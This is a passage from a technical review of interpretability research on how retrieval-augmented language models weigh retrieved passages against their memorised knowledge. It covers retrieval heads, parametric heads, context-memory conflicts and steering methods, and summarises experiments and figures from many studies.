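Once either the passage or memory has pushed the probability of an answer close to 1, the other can raise it only slightly, however much it adds to the logit. Suppose "Dublin" has one rival, and the passage raises the logit of "Dublin" by 4 relative to that rival while memory raises it by 3. Together they give "Dublin" a probability of 0.999, and removing memory lowers this only to 0.982. Without the passage, the same contribution from memory would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.95.

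The results suggest something like this happened. Hiding the answer word in the passages lowered the answer's probability by only 20% to 25%, whereas hiding the subject lowered it by 95% in Llama 2 when the model had no passages. If the passage had been the only source, the first drop should have been much larger. Some of the remaining probability may have come through other words that had picked up "Dublin" in earlier layers, and some may have come from memory, but the knockout can't separate the two. The passages also mention Boland by name, so the feed-forward layers could have recalled her birthplace at those positions. Knocking out the question's subject didn't block that route.

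The causal tracing evidence is harder to dismiss because the noise covered the passages as well as the subject, so the answer was no longer cleanly readable. But this made the comparison uneven, because adding passages extended the noise from the few tokens of the subject's name to about a hundred more words, and a single restored value had to counteract all of it. A fairer baseline would have been noised passages of the same length that never contained the answer.

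The wording of the prompt is another problem, because it told the models to complete the sentence using the context "and not prior knowledge". *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows that such an instruction can keep a generator from using what it knows. Its generator answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Wadhwa and colleagues left instruction-tuned models for future work, so the wording may have affected their models less, but they didn't test this.

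The experiments support the narrower claim that when a short, clean passage states the answer, the generator can answer without the usual route from the question's subject. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) is consistent with this. Its interventions could shift a model towards copying or towards recall, but shifting it towards recall took a stronger intervention and made the output much less fluent. Researchers would need passages that contradict the model's memory to show that it isn't using that memory.

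### Relevance and copying in Atlas

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, used such passages. They studied the generator of Atlas, which has an encoder that processes the question and passage and a decoder that writes the answer. The researchers kept about 1,250 questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage, so they knew its memory held the answer. They then replaced the answer in the passage with a false one of the same type and measured

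$$Y=\log\frac{P(\text{false answer}\mid\text{passage})}{P(\text{true answer}\mid\text{passage})}$$

The researchers' examples for the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" show when Atlas copies:

| Claim about Milan in the passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's official capital from 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Well known in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| A capital since 1634, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.51 |
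| Well known, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Italy's official capital from 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

Atlas copied "Milan" when the passage mentioned Sweden and answered from memory when it didn't. Its test of relevance looks rather crude, since a passage about Milan being well known in Sweden doesn't answer the question.

Farahani and Johansson patched values from the run with the false answer into the run with the true one to find out what carries the copied answer. Suppose Y is −4.4 with the original passage and 3.9 with the altered one, a total effect of 8.3. If patching the city's hidden state at one layer brings Y to 0, that state accounts for 4.4 of the 8.3. On average, the answer's tokens had by far the largest effects, and other tokens had effects close to zero.

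A separate experiment tested what makes Atlas copy. The passage always contained the false answer, and the researchers added noise either to the subject ("Sweden") or to the words expressing the relation ("capital of"). They then restored clean values one at a time. The largest effects came from the subject and relation tokens in the early layers and from the answer tokens in the later layers. The subject and the relation mattered about equally overall, although the subject seems to decide the outcome in the Milan examples.

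Farahani and Johansson interpret this as two processes, in which Atlas first evaluates whether the passage is relevant and then copies from it. The order of the layers supports this, but a single process could produce the same pattern. The answer token could gradually take in information from the words around it, and the decoder would copy it only if the result matched the question. Under both interpretations, copying depends on a match, so the passage doesn't simply replace the model's memory.

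In Atlas, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered more for copying than attention did. Farahani and Johansson suggest that these layers translate the answer from the encoder's format into one the decoder can use. If so, the result may apply only to models with separate encoders and decoders, which most current generators don't have. Atlas was also trained to use retrieved passages, and they caution that models without such training may evaluate relevance differently. Their main results used one-sentence template passages, but they found similar patterns with passages from Atlas's own retriever.

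### Heads that copy

In decoder-only models, the copying has to go through attention heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, set out to find which ones. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. A head earned credit for a token if the model wrote a token from the needle while the head's highest attention weight was on that same token. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set that head h copied, the head's retrieval score is

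$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average reached 0.1. In the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models they tested, about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Chat models and long-context versions mostly used the same retrieval heads as the base models they came from.

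One needle advised visitors to San Francisco to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. When the researchers disabled some of the strongest retrieval heads, the model recovered only part of this, such as the sandwich without the park. When they disabled more, it wrote fluent sentences with invented advice. With 50 retrieval heads disabled, every model's score on the test fell below 50. Disabling random heads had a much smaller effect.

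Disabling retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct reduced F1 by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles, but the model evidently had other ways of using an article. Disabling the heads barely affected benchmark answers that the model gave directly, presumably from memory, but it did harm answers that the model reached by writing out its reasoning, which requires looking back at the question and earlier steps.

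The score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that help the model paraphrase a passage or reason over it. The paper also cites evidence that heads found with this score don't carry over well between domains.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study, questions whether the set of retrieval heads is fixed. It applied Wu and colleagues' test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some point. The study also compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 highest-scoring ones. The number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one set was 0.35, which the paper presents as low.

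With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, the measure can't exceed 0.65, so a value of 0.35 is higher than it seems. It means that eight or nine of the 13 active heads were on the list. The fixed list therefore includes most of the heads that copy a typical token, but misses a minority that changes from token to token.

Lin and colleagues argue that this minority matters. Disabling the heads active at each token did far more damage than disabling the same number from the fixed list, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had disabled 20. But they chose the active heads after seeing which ones attended to the token the model was about to write, which gives that set an advantage. They also found that the model's last hidden state predicts which heads will copy one or two tokens later, and interpret this as planning. This evidence is correlational, and a model's next few steps are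 easy to predict anyway when it is halfway through copying a sentence.

### Heads for the question, the passage and memory

Copying is only part of the job, because the generator also has to work out what to copy. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (no relation to the Atlas model), sorted heads by what they contribute to an answer instead of where they attend. They used a method called AttnLRP, which starts from the answer's logit and passes credit backwards through the layers until every head has a share. For each head h, they compared its average credit R in two situations:

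$$D_h=\mathbb{E}\big[R_h(\text{false answer})\mid\text{false passage}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[R_h(\text{true answer})\mid\text{no passage}\big]$$

The 100 heads with the highest values are "in-context heads", which contribute mainly when the answer comes from a passage. The 100 with the lowest values are "parametric heads", which contribute mainly when the answer comes from memory. A head that contributes equally in both cases gets a value near zero and falls into neither group.

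The researchers tested these groups by switching off heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Switching off 20 heads from the relevant group reduced recall (how much of the reference answer appears in the response) by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and setting. Switching off 20 in-context heads did about as much harm as switching off 100 heads chosen by a score based on attention alone.

Removing parametric heads hardly affected answers when the question came with a passage. Like the knockout result, this is weak evidence for the shortcut claim, because the model could still read the answer in the passage. When the passage was false, removing these heads slightly increased the share of answers that followed it, which suggests that memory had still been steering some answers away from the passage.

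Removing in-context heads also made the model worse at answering questions without a passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads process the question, so they split them into "task heads", whose credit comes from the question, and "retrieval heads", whose credit comes from the answer in the passage. For example, if a passage falsely claims that Mike Tyson was a firefighter and the question asks what he has worked as, task heads respond to the question and retrieval heads to the word "firefighter". Credit from the question peaked in the middle layers and credit from the answer in later ones.

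To check these roles, the researchers tried to trigger each one separately, using short biographies:

- They took the outputs of task heads from a prompt with a question, such as one about a birthplace, and added them to a biography with no question. Such a reusable output is called a function vector. The model usually responded as if it had received the question.
- They took the outputs of parametric heads from a statement about one person and added them to a question about somebody else. The model sometimes gave the first person's details.
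- They hid the title of a poem in a biography and raised the retrieval heads' attention to it. The model usually copied the title.

The table gives the recall for each test, with the result for randomly chosen heads in brackets.

| Heads | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Parametric | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| Retrieval | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

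This is strong causal evidence for the task and retrieval heads, since activating them is usually enough to produce the behaviour. Activating the parametric heads worked in less than half of cases, perhaps because much of a model's information about a person is stored in its feed-forward layers, which the study didn't examine. The task heads are also specific to answering questions. They didn't work for translation, for which the researchers found a different set of 15 heads.

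*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) supports the separation with a different method. Patching about ten attention heads recovered most of the model's behaviour when answering from a passage, and these heads overlapped little with those used for answering from memory. In Vicuna and Phi-3, feed-forward layers mattered little for answers from a passage and much more for answers from memory. This is close to the traditional division of labour and quite unlike what Farahani and Johansson found in Atlas.

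Kahardipraja and colleagues also used the retrieval heads to trace where an answer came from. They applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position to get the score L_h that it adds for the answer token. A linear probe learned a weight w_h for each head and used the weighted scores to predict whether the token came from the passage or from memory. To find the token's source, they combined these values with each head's attention A_h(j) to position j:

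$$\hat{\jmath}=\arg\max_j\sum_h w_h\,L_h\,A_h(j)$$

The probe separated the two origins with a ROC AUC of 94% to 98% (50% is chance). The predicted position was right 97% of the time in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 84% in Gemma. This method needs no extra run of the generator. However, the training passages all contradicted the true answer, so each answer had a clear origin. When the passage and the model's memory both contain "Warsaw", the probe may correctly detect copying without showing that the answer depended on the passage.

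### Stages of processing

These head studies place the processing of the question before the copying of the answer. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a more detailed sequence. They gave five base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, a question and one passage that contained the answer. At each layer they added up the attention weights between the answer's tokens in the passage and three other parts of the prompt: the rest of the passage, the question, and the final words that prompt the model to answer. They describe four overlapping stages:

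1. In "knowledge refinement", the answer's tokens interact mainly with the rest of the passage.
2. In "knowledge elicitation", information about the answer flows increasingly into the question.
3. In "knowledge expression", it flows to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its response.
4. In "knowledge contestation", in the last layers, that flow declines and the passage's answer competes with the one from memory.

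The evidence for the first three stages is correlational, since it describes where attention goes, but the second also has a causal test. Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the passage's answer and the question during each stage and measured the change in the final probabilities. Blocking attention during elicitation had a larger effect for more relevant passages, so they infer that the model judges relevance at this stage. This would be the counterpart of Farahani and Johansson's finding in Atlas.

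The evidence for the fourth stage is weaker. Wang and colleagues infer a contest between the passage's answer and the remembered one because the attention flow declines in the last layers, while a gradient-based measure suggests that more of it would still help. But attention might also decline because the last position already has the answer. Wang and colleagues also use the logit lens, which shows both answers from the middle layers onwards. Both must be present for a contest, but their presence doesn't prove there is one.

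They also looked for single neurons in the feed-forward layers that specialise in one source. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active with a passage and without one, scaled the two rates so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

$$\text{KAPE}=-\big(p_{\text{int}}\log p_{\text{int}}+p_{\text{ext}}\log p_{\text{ext}}\big)$$

A neuron that is equally active in both cases scores 0.69, and one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.33. The researchers switched off the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, except those that were rarely active. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA when the passage contained the answer.

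| Neurons switched off | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 50.2 |
| Those active mainly without a passage ("internal") | 49.4 | 45.4 |
| Those active mainly with a passage ("external") | 43.3 | 41.6 |

The middle row is weak evidence against the shortcut claim. If the model didn't use its memory when the passage contains the answer, switching off "internal" neurons should change nothing, but it lowered Llama's score by 6.6 percentage points. However, these neurons were labeled internal because they are active without a passage, so they may respond to short prompts or help with language in general. The published comparison also has no control that switches off random neurons, so some of the drop may come from damaging any part of the network.

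When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the passage with a false one, the feed-forward layers added less to the logit of the passage's answer, while the contribution from attention barely changed. They conclude that feed-forward layers check whether external information is accurate. A simpler explanation is that these layers add some support for the true answer from memory, which helps the passage's answer only when the passage is right and requires no checking. Wang and colleagues picked passages that overlapped little with the model's own answer, but this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because a model can give the true answer some support from memory without ranking it first.

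### Passages as weights

In all these experiments, the passage enters the generator as text, and attention has to carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Parametric RAG instead turns each passage into a small change to the generator's weights and leaves the text out. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods, which makes it a useful test of what information each can carry.

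The changes take the form of adapters made with a technique called LoRA. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

$$W'=W+s\,BA$$

Here s is a fixed scale, and B has only r columns and A only r rows. Tang and colleagues used r = 2 and placed the adapters in the feed-forward layers. For each passage, the generator first writes a paraphrase and three questions with answers. Training then fits the adapter to this material while W stays fixed. When a query arrives, the system adds up the adapters Δθᵢ of the k retrieved passages and answers from the query alone:

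$$\hat y=\arg\max_y P\Big(y\;\Big|\;q;\;\theta+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta\theta_i\Big)$$

Earlier work had reported that adapters alone beat ordinary RAG on several benchmarks, but it used F1, which penalises extra words. Tang and colleagues give the example of a question about what the singer Tamar Braxton fractured in an accident. "Her nose" scores 1.0, while "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" scores 0.33. When they counted any response containing the right answer as correct, adapters alone scored 2.5 and 3.9 percentage points lower than text for two of three models across four common datasets, and 1.9 points higher for the third.

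Such datasets are a poor test of what an adapter stores, because the generator may have learned many of the answers in training. The researchers therefore collected 300 news articles from 2025, which were too recent to be in the models' training data, and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to write 600 questions about them. They supplied the right passages directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

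| Model | No passage | Adapters only | Text only | Text and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

Providing the passage as text raised accuracy by 54 to 57 points, while adapters alone raised it by only 2 to 5. The adapters carry some new information, but they lose most of the names, numbers and other details needed to answer the questions. A faster variant, which uses a separate network to produce the adapters instead of training one for each passage, did no better than using no passage. Its adapters were almost identical whatever the passage contained.

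Adding adapters to the text gained another 6 to 7 points, even though adapters achieve little alone. Tang and colleagues believe that adapters carry the general meaning of a passage and help the generator find and combine details in the text. In support of this, adapters for passages from the same article were somewhat more alike than those for passages from different articles, though the two groups overlapped heavily.

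The researchers also used the score from Sun and colleagues' ReDeEP, which measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the logit lens's prediction. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adapters raised the score mostly in the late layers. Some increase is unsurprising, since the researchers put the adapters in the feed-forward layers. Its location in the late layers is more informative, but the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, so the score might miss changes there.

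The gain could also arise because the adapters teach the generator how to answer questions, since their training data includes question-answer pairs. Tang and colleagues tested this with a single general adapter trained on 400 examples drawn from many passages. They compared text plus this general adapter with text plus the passages' own adapters, using the correct passages from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The passages' own adapters did better by 4 to 10 points in four of six comparisons. The difference was negligible in the fifth, and the general adapter did better by 7 points in the sixth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowledge of the particular passages, but some comes from practice at the task.

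The combination also followed passages that contradicted the generator's memory more often than text alone did, and it was more robust when some retrieved passages were irrelevant. However, the adapters need a lot of storage. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the adapter for one passage has about 1.76 million parameters and takes up 6.7 megabytes. Adapters for the 21 million Wikipedia passages in Lewis and colleagues' original system would take up about 140 terabytes.

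## How the model chooses between retrieved text and what it remembers

Researchers call it a context-memory conflict when a passage contradicts what the generator remembers. Much of the evidence on how models choose between the two answers comes from prompts like the false statement about Poland's capital.

### Size, frequency and wording

Yu and colleagues made nearly 63,000 of these prompts by pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others. They ran them on Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in it. The models gave the remembered capital more often when the country was common in the training text. They were also less likely to repeat the false capital from the prompt when that city was common, so they repeated "Beijing" less often than "Palikir", the capital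 of Micronesia. Larger models answered from memory more often, and this change began with the most common countries.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a given book. Larger models again tended to answer from memory more often, with a rank correlation between parameter count and share of remembered answers of 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the kind of fact. Part of this effect arises because small models remember less. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the book authors even without a conflict, so their failure to answer from memory doesn't show how they treat passages. Capitals are a fairer test because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew at least 85% of them. The correlation for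 capitals was 0.48.

The frequency effect appeared in 17 of the 31 models but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts well, or that their frequency measure doesn't match Qwen3's training data. A simpler explanation may be that these two models answered from memory too rarely for frequency to predict when they would. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time and Qwen3-32B gave it 2.1% of the time.

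Post-training (the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model) had no consistent effect on the share of remembered answers. Averaged over all six kinds of fact, it lowered that share by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the assistant version and lowered it by 5.0 points in the reasoning version. All the models received plain text instead of the chat format that tuned models are designed for. This kept the prompts identical, but the tuned models may behave differently in normal use.

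Even irrelevant text could change the outcome. When the researchers put about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of Pythia 2.8B's answers that came from the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. With the same prose before the false statement, the share was only 41%, so the model wasn't just copying the most recent statement. Outside Pythia, the filler raised the share by up to 23 points in some models and lowered it by up to 39 points in others. But a coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim raised the share in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

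The wording of the question mattered most. Given "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", Qwen3-14B never answered from memory. Given "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it answered from memory 95% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but its results include this one of 95.) With the preceding sentence included, the second prompt reads "The capital of Poland is London. Of course, the capital of Poland is". This looks like the start of a correction, so the model may just be continuing the text sensibly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model still answered from memory 71% of the time without "Of course".

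### Three regimes

Results from different prompts are therefore hard to compare. One earlier study found that models kept their own answer 47% of the time, and another found that they adopted the passage's answer 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies tested different situations, or different kinds of passage, and proposes three "regimes", each with its own main influence on the answer:

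1. The model sees a contradicting passage and nothing else. The quality of the passage matters most.
2. The model has already stated its own answer when the passage arrives. How well it knows the fact matters most.
3. The instructions say which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

He tested the framework on five models with questions from PopQA and a single false sentence as the passage. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The first two columns cover 450 questions and the third covers 100.

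| Model | Passage alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. The false sentence was the same in both conditions, so this is strong evidence that instructions can determine which answer a model gives.

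In the second regime, after stating its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.0% of the best known. This fits Yu and colleagues' frequency effect. When the passage came alone, most models followed it nearly every time, so there was again little variation for popularity to explain.

The evidence that stating an answer first makes the difference is weaker. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 followed the passage 98.2% of the time when the prompt put the model's earlier answer in the same message ("You said..."), and 84.0% when the answer was in an earlier turn of the conversation. But the second prompt also added the words "New source disagrees", which could have made the model less likely to follow the passage. The claim about passage quality comes from comparing older studies, since his test didn't vary it. Fouilhé and colleagues'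 results with coherent passages do support that claim.

### Competing heads

The regimes classify prompts but don't explain what happens inside the generator. Yu and colleagues searched Pythia-1.4b for influential heads, and the most influential was a "memory head" in layer 15, which favours the remembered answer. When they multiplied its value vectors, which carry the information the head passes on, by −0.7, answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86% and remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. About a third of the gain came from prompts for which the model had previously named neither the prompt's city nor the remembered one. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%.

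This switches the model between memory and the prompt only for geography. The head mostly promotes place names. When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to CounterFact, a dataset with many kinds of facts, both remembered answers and answers from the prompt became less common. The head probably supplies remembered places and has no general role in choosing a source.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Using the logit lens, they found that attention contributed more to the false answer's lead than the feed-forward layers did. The most active heads all attended to "Google", and those that favoured "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the score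 of "Google".

This suggests an odd way to restore the true answer, which is to make those heads attend to the false one *more*. Ortu and colleagues multiplied a single attention weight, from the last position i to the false answer's position j:

$$A_{ij}\leftarrow\alpha A_{ij}$$

Suppose a head gives "Google" an attention weight of 0.1 and lowers its logit by 0.4. Multiplying the weight by α = 5 raises it to 0.5, and the head then lowers the logit by 2. Changing a few such weights substantially strengthened recall of the true answer.

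In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested how far these findings extend. The original study was meant to include only facts the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but they found that just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 met this condition. After they corrected the selection, the main findings held in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were far less specialised. One head clearly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several.

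When a question ("What company developed iPhone?") replaced the prompt's second sentence, which had repeated the first, the false answer's logit fell markedly. The original prompt had therefore partly measured the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. More than half of the original data concerned vehicles, computers and electronics, and changing the attention weights didn't work for subjects that were rare in that data. In some categories, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains the name of its maker.

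Other researchers found heads that work for more kinds of facts. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used path patching, which tests an activation's effect along a chosen route through the model. They identified memory heads and context heads, and switched off one group or the other. Averaged over eight models, this method, called PH3, increased the use of memory by 44.0% and the use of the passage by 38.5%. Heads that they found using capitals also worked for other relations, and heads found with bare statements of fact also worked with longer documents. (Sun and colleagues use a related method, AARF, against unsupported answers.)

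PH3's results may differ from Yu and colleagues' because the heads were selected differently. Yu and colleagues chose one head that strongly affected the logits of city names, so they were likely to find a head for geography. PH3 adjusts several heads chosen for their causal effects.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) question whether labels such as "memory head" are stable. They found that the same component can contribute to the model's use of both retrieved text and memory, which they call the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary of the results, heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the combined effect of several interventions can differ from the sum of their separate effects. One likely reason the effects don't add up is that changing an early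 head also changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently from when the researchers measured them.

Li, Chen and Tong's method, JuICE, runs the model twice to reduce this problem and can steer the model towards either source without further training. They tested it on 11 datasets and 6 model architectures and report better results than earlier methods. They also built ParaConflict, the dataset that Fouilhé and colleagues took their facts from.

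### Directions and features

If heads change roles, it may be easier to control the combined result in the residual stream. *To Copy or Not to Copy* describes two such attempts. In the first, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a task that required them to choose between the prompt and prior knowledge. They then found a one-dimensional direction in a single layer that works like a knob. If **u** is a unit vector in that direction, a researcher can set the knob to a value c by replacing only that part of the hidden state:

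$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+(c-\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

If **u**ᵀ**h** is 2 and the researcher sets c to −2, the formula subtracts 4**u** from **h** and leaves everything at right angles to **u** unchanged. Changing c switches the model between relying on the prompt and relying on memory. This is causal evidence that the direction affects which source the model uses, but the fine-tuning may have created or sharpened that direction, so it doesn't show that ordinary models resolve conflicts with a single number.

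The second attempt, SpARE (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that correlate with whether the model uses the prompt or its memory, then changes their values to push the model towards one source.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* itself takes a third route, which requires neither fine-tuning nor an autoencoder. For the question "On which continent is Elkhorn Ridge located?", the true answer is Antarctica. The researchers wrote two sentences containing a false answer. One claims that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, and the other says that the Americas have become a popular source of heirloom seeds. They collected 7,642 such examples covering 27 relations and averaged the hidden states at chosen positions, such as that of the false answer. The difference between the averages gives the steering vector:

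$$\mathbf{v}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{irrelevant}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{relevant}},\qquad \mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

A positive α makes a relevant sentence look more like an irrelevant one, so the model should answer from memory. A negative α should make it copy from the prompt. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B almost never gave the true answer when the prompt contained a confident false statement. With α = 30, it gave the true answer to up to 66% of the PopQA questions. In the other test, where the prompt mentioned the false answer only vaguely, α = −3 made the model copy that answer in up to 34% of cases. The corresponding peaks for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model were 25% and 15%.

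The paper's subtitle, "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall", refers to the stronger intervention and greater loss of fluency that recall involves, though it seems to contradict these figures. Copying needed only a tenth of the steering strength, and it worked whether the researchers changed the hidden states at the subject, the false answer or the end of the prompt, while recall worked only at the false answer.

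The researchers attribute this to how steering affects attention. The vector can induce copying just by strengthening attention to a word already in the prompt, but to induce recall it has to suppress that attention enough for the weaker signal from memory to determine the answer. When they steered at the false answer's position, later attention to that word fell, attention to the question's subject rose, and the true answer overtook the false one. Steering at the end of the prompt reduced copying but didn't restore the true answer, which they suggest is because the model was already treating the false answer as true by that point.

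The comparison was somewhat uneven. The models had instructions to copy an answer from the text if it contained one and to use their own knowledge only if it didn't, which alone could make copying easier to induce. The recall test also started from a confident false statement, while the copying test started from a vague mention. But Yu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry without any such instruction. Their best intervention raised copied answers by 60 percentage points and remembered answers by only 7.

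### When the question contains a picture

A passage can also lose influence because the model takes longer to identify the subject of the question. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested this in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* with vision-language models, which accept text and images. In their main experiment, the passage was always text, and the question identified a person, building or artwork by either name or picture. For each model, they kept only cases where it could recognise the subject and recall the true fact without a conflicting passage. The table gives the percentage of answers from memory for selected models and facts.

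| Fact and model | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a building, Gemma 3 12B | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Artist of a work, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Artist of a work, Ministral 3 14B | 37.4% | 84.7% |
| Artist of a work, Gemma 3 27B | 13.1% | 6.7% |
| Birth year, Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Pictures usually made the models rely more on memory. The gap varied enormously, though, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed hardly any.

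Paraselli and colleagues propose that the difference comes from timing. When the question names the Eiffel Tower, the model's early layers can match the name to the passage. Attention to the passage then reduces how much the feed-forward layers add from memory at the name's position. The model needs more layers to identify a picture, and by the time it does, the feed-forward layers have already added the remembered fact.

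To test this, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the passage. When the subject was given by name, the models then relied much more on memory. Most of this effect disappeared when they also restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, so the effect had come mainly through those layers. When the subject was shown in a picture, blocking attention changed little.

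They then took hidden states for the picture from a late layer and inserted them into the first layer, so the model could identify the subject earlier. Answers from memory fell to nearly the rate for named subjects. This is good evidence that timing matters, but the published rate covers only remembered answers, so some of the fall could reflect a shift to answers that match neither source. The results also suggest why the knockout experiments behind the shortcut claim found so little use of the subject's name. The passage may already have suppressed recall in those experiments.

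Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably close the gap between names and pictures. In Ministral 3 8B, it lowered the share of remembered answers for both but left the two shares about 31 points apart.

In a further experiment, the passage showed a picture of the Eiffel Tower instead of naming it, and said that the pictured building was in Tokyo. When the question named the building, the models now answered from memory more often. When the question used the identical picture, they followed the passage more often than with a text passage, but this effect was weaker when the question used a different photograph of the same subject. A system that retrieves pictures may therefore ignore a correction because the user's photo doesn't closely match the retrieved one.

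### Adjusting the output probabilities

All these methods change something inside the model. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes only the final probabilities. It runs the generator with and without the passage c and increases the probability of each token w in proportion to how much the passage raised it:

$$\tilde p(w)\;\propto\;p(w\mid q,c)\left(\frac{p(w\mid q,c)}{p(w\mid q)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

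Jiang and colleagues' measure of a passage's usefulness has the same form. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the generator gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 without a passage and 0.6 with a passage that gives London as the capital.

| | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| With the passage | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
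| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With α = 1, the unscaled value for "London" is 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 and the value for "Warsaw" is 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4, so "London" gets a probability of 1.6/2.0 = 0.80. The method has let the passage determine the answer, which in this case is wrong.

CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, propose, can push in either direction and acts only on tokens where it detects a conflict. To find them, it uses a measure called Confidence Gain, which compares the entropy H of the probabilities before and after adding the passage:

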